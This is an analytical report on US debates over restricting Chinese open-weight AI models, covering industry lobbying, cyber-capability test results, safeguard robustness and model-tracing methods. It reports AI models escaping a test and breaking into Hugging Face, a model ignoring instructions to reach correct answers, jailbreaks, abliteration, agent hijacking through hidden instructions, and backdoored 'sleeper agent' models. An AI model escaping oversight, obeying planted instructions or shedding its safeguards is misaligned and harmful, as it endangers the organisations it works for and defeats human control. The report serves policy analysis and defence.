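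On 22 July nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump, the commerce secretary and the White House science adviser through a new group, the Little Tech Association. The signatories included Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, and the privacy company Proton. They wanted strong American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" after a ban, The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported. His figure is a guess, and it exceeds the number of companies that signed the letters.

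Larger companies followed two days later with a joint statement. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text and adds Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX as signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August, but Anthropic did not sign.

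The joint statement calls for the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It defends distillation as a common technique and calls for narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying. It never mentions China, so a company could sign it to protect its own open models without promising to defend Kimi. The startups, by contrast, asked directly for foreign models.

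### Who would gain

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than the statement he helped write. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. He also acknowledged that Nvidia stood to benefit, saying, "Free AI should be great for chips." Six weeks after the statement, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face.

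The other signatories have interests too. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that Replit, which sells AI coding tools but doesn't make its own models, benefits from cheaper ones. She suggests that OpenAI may be more worried about officials deciding which models a company can release.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an AI investor and White House adviser, called the leading closed laboratories a duopoly in revenue from AI models and accused them of wanting their open competitors eliminated. He can't easily prove what the laboratories want, but he has a stronger case that they would gain from a ban.

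### Price, control and inspection

The first argument for open weights is that they lower prices. Ramaswamy and Perault, whose firm invests in startups, cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved $25 billion that year. The estimate covers open models from every country, so a ban on Chinese models would lose only the part of the saving that American and European open models couldn't provide.

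Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, trained the Chinese model Kimi K3 further on legal data and released the result in August as Tenet. Tenet set a new record on a test of contract work and costs less than a quarter as much to run as the leading models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026). Sacks argued that restricting open models would cripple American innovation such as Tenet but do nothing to stop Chinese laboratories from releasing "the next Kimi".

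Companies can also run open weights on their own servers, without sending their data to China or to an American AI company. Even so, DoorDash, which signed the longer version of the joint statement, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis, Fortune (2026) reported.

Huang dismissed the idea that a downloaded model gives Beijing a "backdoor", because a company can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Sandboxing is a good answer to the worry about data leaving the company, but a weaker one for coding models, because programmers use the generated code outside the sandbox, along with any flaws the model introduced.

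Open weights let outside researchers experiment on a model, for example by changing part of it and measuring what it then does. They can rarely do this with a closed model. They have to experiment because a model's weights are billions of numbers with no obvious meaning and can't be read line by line like open-source software. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The government could address that concern by exempting researchers, as several of the rules on official devices already do.

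The joint statement also warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves essential technology with a handful of providers. Publishing weights spreads control over how people use a model, but not over who trains it. A market full of open models can also have single points of failure, since a flaw in Qwen could pass into many of its more than 100,000 derivatives.

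### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Their best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face gives its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The models, working as a system of agents, uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face processed such files and let them run their own code on the company's machines. They then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

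Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models through their developers' APIs. This meant sending the models large numbers of genuine attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) identifies the blocked models as American.

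The company switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attack data and stolen credentials also stayed inside the company, whereas they would have left it if a commercial provider had allowed the work.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI had been testing the intruding models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Keeping the weights private had not contained the models.

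The incident is good evidence that security teams should have a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for Chinese models in particular, since an American open model of similar ability would have worked as well. Closed developers could also loosen restrictions for verified investigators, though the attack data would still leave the victim's servers. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an emergency, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

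### *The Open-Weight Paradox*

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions might even make AI less safe. If a government restricted open weights and offered nothing in their place, people would still want cheap AI that they control. Some would use the models secretly, some would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others would turn to suppliers outside the reach of Western regulators. Auditors would then see very little of the activity they could once partly see.

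Gomes supports this with evidence from other restrictions. After the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In 2025, the research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders, and 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

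Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many people obey them. One employee who breaks the rules is enough to put an organisation among the 69%. Neither example shows that the hidden use did more harm than the open use it replaced.

Evasion would probably also depend on the model's size. Anyone can hide a small Qwen model on a laptop, but few companies could run Kimi K3 secretly. If American hosts had to drop K3, a bank would probably switch openly to another model, while a startup might use a host abroad. Secret use would be most common among small models, which are generally the least dangerous.

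Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They also did this to Meta's open-weight Llama-2. The experiment does not show that the danger is equal, because OpenAI can still switch off the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, which stays on its servers.

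Gomes would go beyond leaving weights alone and build controls into the chips, so that a chip could prove what it was running and authorities could limit large jobs that lacked such proof. An international body would oversee the system. Nvidia would have to do much more than it would under the joint statement, and older chips would keep working without the controls.

Gomes also expects less activity to go underground if a government pairs restrictions with a good alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. By that reasoning, restricting Chinese models would do less harm once the United States had a competitive open model of its own.

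### Building an American alternative

Many supporters of restrictions also want American alternatives. In a July letter, Senator Tom Cotton recommended that the government "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem" at home (Office of Senator Cotton). The November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China lists its first group of recommendations under the heading "Build the American Alternative." The same month, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

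The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is only roughly three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that Kimi trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months and Ergo trailed them by about six. But users switch to newer open models so quickly that a developer that is always three months late will lose many of them to the Chinese release.

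Money is a large part of the problem. The developer of a closed model can charge for every use. If it publishes the weights under a permissive licence, any host can sell the same model without paying to train it. Open models therefore suit companies that earn money in other ways. Huang says Nvidia has put more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and each one gives people another reason to buy its chips. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reports that investors are looking for an American open model as powerful as the Chinese ones, partly because companies don't want to depend on one or two suppliers.

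Congress has made a small start. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would publicise the risks of Chinese models, would also direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models by identifying barriers to their use and coordinating with companies. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026) and still had to go to the full committee.

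*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the bill a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" in Washington. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but promotion and warnings won't make an American model cheaper or better. The joint statement's request for computing power and shared training data more directly addresses the cost of building one.

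Supporters of open weights doubt Cotton's view that restrictions would help American models in the meantime. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that bans reduce the incentive to innovate. It compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which keep the cars out and have raised prices. The comparison is imperfect, because a carmaker protected by tariffs can sell more cars, whereas the developer of a free model may earn nothing from extra users. If Kimi disappeared, much of the new revenue would probably go to closed developers, which have no need to publish their weights.

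### Countries that make neither kind of model

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model. In June 2026 they learned how easily they could lose access to American ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The models stayed offline for almost three weeks, according to *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, by the startup lobby group Engine.

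A group of American senators told the administration that such unpredictable decisions increase the incentive to adopt Chinese open weights (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). One of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, warned that customers abroad "will plan around that uncertainty".

Open weights protect these customers from losing access to a model. A Portuguese hospital that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. The hospital can depend on the model because no government can recall it, which is also why governments worry about dangerous open models.

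Open weights have limits as a hedge. Gomes cites 2024 research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and specialised AI chips in only 30 of those. Countries without such chips can run small models on ordinary servers, but not Kimi K3. Beijing could also withhold the next version of Qwen. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable but also more politically exposed hedge than people commonly assume. They advise smaller countries to combine open weights with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and better basic cybersecurity.

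An American open model would suit such countries well, because Washington couldn't withdraw it after release. That is a problem for Cotton, who wants other countries to build on American models partly for the "dependencies" that result. An open model would win goodwill and users but give Washington much less leverage than a closed service it can switch off.

### Weights that are already public

Airbnb might give up Qwen for a better American model, but attackers could still use Kimi K3. An American developer could even add to the danger by publishing a model that matched the best Chinese ones at breaking into computers, because attackers could copy it and remove its safeguards just as easily.

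The joint statement concedes that developers can't control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders will have the same models. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, agrees with much of the statement and calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But in his July post for Anthropic, he wrote that broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His main worry is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

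The defence argument is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, although Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. There is no similar fix for a population exposed to a new virus. Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 is a reason to publish models that help people defend computers, but it is not a reason to publish one that could help someone make such a virus.

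## Are Chinese open-weight models more dangerous? The test evidence

People who call Chinese open-weight models dangerous may be worried about four things. A model may be able to help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. It may have weak safeguards, so that it helps almost anyone who asks. It may behave in ways its users don't expect, for example by repeating Chinese propaganda or putting flaws in the code it writes. Or it may send users' data to China. Some of these risks come from the developer's nationality and others from the publication of the weights, so a rule that addresses one cause may not address the other.

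| Risk | What Chinese origin adds | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Little; an American model with the same abilities could do the same harm | Anyone can use the capability, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Weak safeguards | Depends on how carefully the developer trained the model to refuse | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Hidden or biased behaviour | Censorship, and the possibility that Beijing demands a backdoor | Outsiders can study the weights, but may still miss a hidden behaviour |
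| Data sent abroad | Chinese law applies to a service run from China | Users can avoid the risk by running the model themselves |

Testing matters least for the data risk, which depends mainly on who runs the model. Many of the public results on the other risks come from CAISI, the testing centre of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the outcome. When CAISI published its test of DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was clear that "American AI dominates". British and Japanese government institutes have since run some of the same tests, which makes the main numbers easier to trust.

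### What the models can do

In 2025 Chinese models were clearly less capable than American ones. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks and found the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. An attacker who could get around an American company's safeguards therefore had better tools available than DeepSeek's models.

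Testers now often use ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a version of V8 with the flaw, along with the fix, and tries to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants. The benchmark scores 16 results, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like.

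In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai's June model scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. But according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Both results can be true because a model can be good at finding flaws and still be unable to write working exploits for them.

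Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. To compare models tested on different tasks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time.

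The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and released their results four days before Moonshot published the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models scored 76% on average and achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so these scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

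The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, it would have received few about advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks those requests. This is speculation, but if it is correct, safeguards on American models also limit what competitors can copy from them.

K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

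Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders, and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders might notice the failed attempts.

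### GLM-5.3

Within weeks, K3 was no longer a good guide to what open-weight models could do. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description on Hugging Face, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training, so a large increase in hacking ability did not require training a new model from scratch.

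Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October, described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). At first GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning and reran the test, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, or 52%, and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven tasks.

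If the institute had stopped after the first run, it would have reported that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. An attacker can keep adjusting the settings until the model works, so the institute warns against treating a low score as proof that an open-weight model lacks an ability.

| Model | Developer's country and weights | Tester | ExploitBench score | Tasks with arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
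| GLM-5.2 | China, open | Japan's institute | 21% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | China, open | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US, closed | Japan's institute | 33% | At most 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | China, open | Japan's institute | 52% | 7 |
| Leading US models in July 2026, average | US, closed | UK AISI and CAISI | 76% | 20 |

Small differences in the table may not mean much, because the testers used different set-ups. GLM-5.2 scored about 21% in tests by both CAISI and the Japanese institute, but 24% in the joint British and American test. CAISI reported about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, for GLM-5.3. However, it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 is far larger than these differences.

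The exploits worked against V8 running alone. A real browser has further protections, such as a sandbox, that an attacker would also have to defeat. The flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them or working exploits. The test therefore doesn't show that the model can find new flaws. But exploits for known flaws can still work against the many organisations that are slow to install fixes. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, so price would not deter many attackers.

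Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer, multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### The break-ins at South Korean banks

These simulations provide little information about how a model performs against real defenders, so evidence from actual attacks, such as the autumn 2026 break-ins at South Korean banks, is valuable. The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on public reports, says a DeepSeek model powered the attacker's tool, an open-source program for penetration testing. Companies normally use such tools to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before criminals do.

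This second-hand evidence suggests that the attacker used a DeepSeek model, but not that the attack depended on it. The model might have found and exploited the weaknesses largely by itself, or it might mostly have chosen which of the tool's existing programs to run next. The tool's logs, if investigators have them, would show which steps the model carried out and how often a person had to intervene.

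The attacker could probably have chosen a more capable model than DeepSeek's. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 39% for GLM-5.2 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards off. If a weaker model was good enough, the attacker's skill or the banks' poor defences may have mattered more than the model.

How the attacker ran the model also matters, because DeepSeek could have suspended an attacker who used its API but not one who ran the weights privately. Private use is a realistic possibility, as 日本時事新聞 mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud servers they had taken over.

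### How well the safeguards hold

The 2025 tests found much weaker safeguards in the DeepSeek models than in the American ones. CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Without the jailbreak, R1-0528 might have refused many more.

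GLM-5.2 did much better the following July. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model to find the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the best jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working exploit without mentioning any plan to misuse it. An attacker can also leave out the purpose. A developer that blocked such requests would block legitimate security work too, as Hugging Face found. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks either.

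Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. Of these protections, only the training is built into the weights. Screening and monitoring normally use separate software, which someone running the model privately can leave out.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has argued for mandatory testing. But anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and test its safeguards.

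Part of the difference between American and Chinese models in these tests comes from how the models are run. When CAISI tested safeguards in July, it left on the filters that American companies run around their closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 without such filters, as a company that downloaded the weights might run it. An American open-weight model would also lose its developer's filters once someone downloaded it. A company hosting GLM-5.2 could add its own filters, which would make the hosted version safer than the one CAISI tested.

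All of these results also understate what a determined user can do, because the testers left the models' trained refusals in place. CAISI (2026) points out that people who host the weights themselves can get round the safeguards, however robust they are. Some methods, such as abliteration, remove the tendency to refuse from the weights altogether. The House committee estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars, which an ordinary criminal group could afford.

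Better refusals still help against people who misuse a model on impulse or don't know how to alter it. They also matter to a business that runs a public chatbot and doesn't want it to explain how to hack a neighbour's email. But they offer little protection against the attackers who worry governments most.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may last longer than refusal training, because a user would have to teach the model a missing skill instead of just stopping it from refusing. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. An independent test could check how much this weakened the model's hacking ability and how much it would cost to restore that ability by fine-tuning.

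CAISI's results are much less informative about biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI measured only how willing the model was to answer and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a confident answer full of mistakes could score the same as one that would help someone make a weapon. This gap is important because defences against a new virus are slow.

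### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

Weak safeguards can also harm the company using a model. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an AI agent that reads it may obey them instead of its user. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. In the 2025 test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

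That last result complicates the usual advice that companies run Chinese models on their own servers, because a hijacked agent could still send a company's passwords to a criminal.

GLM-5.2 was a clear improvement here too. CAISI planted attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation. None hijacked the model. CAISI then used software that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. The weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek in 2025 is therefore not inherent to Chinese models.

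GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in a separate set of Irregular's tests, which Pogorelec (2026) calls cheating in the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A company can't rely on an agent that does this, but the OpenAI models that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face showed that the behaviour isn't specific to Chinese developers.

Companies can limit the damage from any unreliable agent. TechInformed cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to give agents as little access as possible, use temporary credentials, monitor their behaviour, and decide in advance who can stop them.

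### Censorship, flawed code and backdoors

Censorship is the clearest effect of Chinese origin in the test results. In 2025 DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. On average, its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, its English answers with about 7%, and its Spanish and Arabic answers with very few.

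A company that tested the model only in English would miss most of this bias. It stays in the weights wherever the model runs, though it hardly matters for tasks such as sorting invoices.

Flawed code could do more direct harm. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Without such mentions, 19% of its answers contained serious flaws. The figure rose to 27% when the researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. They ran the published weights themselves, so software on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference.

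CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this deliberately. It suggested that training a model to follow the party's line might have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which affected its code as a side effect. CAISI's published tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not repeat the experiment, so they can't show whether newer models have the same problem. Researchers could repeat it fairly easily by giving each model the same programming tasks many times and changing only the customer's name or location. Reviewers would then count the flaws without knowing which version they were reading. The tests should include American models and names that are sensitive in other countries, to see whether any emotionally charged subject has the same effect.

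A backdoor would be more serious, because someone would have put it there on purpose. CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and the two Kimi models do not include one. But the benchmarks it lists for GLM-5.2 measure abilities, refusals and resistance to hijacking, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor could score normally on all of them.

Such a backdoor is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The result supports Senator Cotton's point that audits offer limited assurance, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has built such a backdoor. An American developer, or a dishonest employee there, could also build one.

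### Comparing Chinese and American open-weight models

Most of these comparisons set Chinese open-weight models against American closed ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of nationality from the effect of publishing the weights. CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking is more useful here because it includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. CVE-Bench and Cybench measure hacking ability, and SWE-Bench Verified measures the ability to fix software problems.

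| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | gpt-oss (US, open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (China, open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (China, open) | GPT-5 (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 42 | 51 | 37 | 66 |
| Cybench | 50 | 40 | 40 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 43 | 56 | 55 | 63 |

On one hacking benchmark, gpt-oss scored higher than both Chinese models, and on the other it scored between them. A ban on Chinese models at the end of 2025 would therefore have left attackers with an American alternative of roughly similar ability.

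GLM-5.3 may have changed that. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's September assessment, which found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That lead gave governments a stronger reason to worry about this particular Chinese model, at least until an American developer released a comparable one. The lead may not last, since Washington is encouraging American companies to release such models.

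There is less evidence on safeguards. CAISI's 2025 test included gpt-oss among the American models, but its summary gives the 8% jailbreak figure for the American models as a group. The American models in CAISI's main results for GLM-5.2 and in the Japanese test of GLM-5.3 were all closed.

### Findings that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would compare GLM-5.3 with the best American open-weight model, currently Amazon's Ergo. Testers would run both on their own servers and give them the same hacking and biology tasks, testing each model first as published and then with its safeguards removed. If the two performed about equally without safeguards, the danger would come from publishing capable weights, and banning Chinese models would do little to reduce it. If GLM-5.3 did much better, there would be a case for restricting it on the basis of its abilities.

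Researchers would also need to know how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. They could randomly assign people with similar skills to use different models or none, then ask them to break into a realistic test network with live defenders. If people using GLM-5.3 succeeded far more often than people using an American open model or a closed model with its normal safeguards, that would be strong evidence that releasing GLM-5.3 had increased the danger. A similar study in biology could use harmless organisms to measure whether a model helps people with laboratory work.

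Hidden malicious behaviour is harder to test for. If two independent laboratories used the same trigger to make a model act maliciously when run from its published weights, they would show that the danger was real. They would still need evidence from inside the developer to prove that someone planted the behaviour deliberately, or that Beijing ordered it. If laboratories in several countries found no backdoor, one would be less likely, but current methods could not rule it out.

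## Could a ban be enforced, and would it be lawful?

If tests showed that a Chinese model was unusually dangerous, banning it would help only if people obeyed the ban or the government could catch those who didn't. The ban would also have to survive in court. The United States has never banned published weights, so most of the evidence comes from research on tracing models, from the treatment of Z.ai under export rules, and from court cases about other kinds of software.

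### The file after a ban

If the Commerce Department banned Kimi K3, Hugging Face would take down Moonshot's page and American hosts would stop selling access, but the weights would still be on ModelScope in China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that people also share models as torrents, which let users send each other pieces of a file without a central server that a government could shut down. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so the file is fairly easy to copy, even though few people can run it.

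A company that already had the weights could keep running them on computers with no internet connection, where regulators would struggle to detect them. It could also try running them through a foreign subsidiary, although Tom's Hardware notes that cloud companies' customer checks and the reach of US export controls would make this harder.

Derivatives would be a bigger problem. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes one IBM model with 146 derivatives over five generations. A ban on Kimi would have to specify how many generations it covered. In his Atlantic Council article, Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative that someone later hosted in Europe.

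### How investigators can trace a derivative

The easiest way to find out which model another was built from is to read what its publisher declares. Hugging Face has a field for naming the parent model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site name no parent. Someone hiding a banned model would leave the field blank or lie.

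Investigators who have both files can compare the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative still closely resembles its parent. One common measure is cosine similarity, where *a* and *b* are the two models' weights listed in the same order:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool measures the similarity between two models by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would normally be a 15-gigabyte download. Identical models score 1, and independently trained models score close to 0. A compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 when compared with the original and 0.003 when compared with an unrelated model of the same shape.

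They also tested the tool on 15 real models and eight possible parents, making 120 pairs. It found all 13 true matches and wrongly matched none of the other 107 pairs. This is a good result, but the test was small. A tool that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in 107 comparisons. If a regulator used such a tool to compare Hugging Face's 2.9 million models with Kimi, it could wrongly match about 29,000 of them. Regulators should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

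A dispute in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to settle an accusation that one model was derived from another. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one statistical measure, where unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

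### What further training and merging do to the evidence

Extensive fine-tuning can weaken the match with the original model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that scores from two direct comparisons of weights dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while another fingerprint, TrFP, stayed close to 1 for all of them.

Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can do more damage. In tests reported in *AttnDiff* (2026), heavy pruning made the direct comparisons useless and badly weakened two methods based on the models' answers. A fingerprint based on how a model distributes its attention across a text still gave similarities of at least 0.98.

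Merging combines the weights of several models, usually by averaging them. If a merged model takes 70% of its weights from one model and 30% from another, any sample of its weights will contain roughly the same mixture:

merged sample ≈ 0.7 × first sample + 0.3 × second sample

Bin Adil and Aamir use this relationship to infer the proportions. For one model with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the correct figures. Their tool needs the parent models for comparison, and fine-tuning after a merge makes the evidence much weaker. But people usually merge models that share a base, so merging two Kimi derivatives would produce another Kimi derivative. The merge would hide the two modifiers' contributions better than it would hide Moonshot's.

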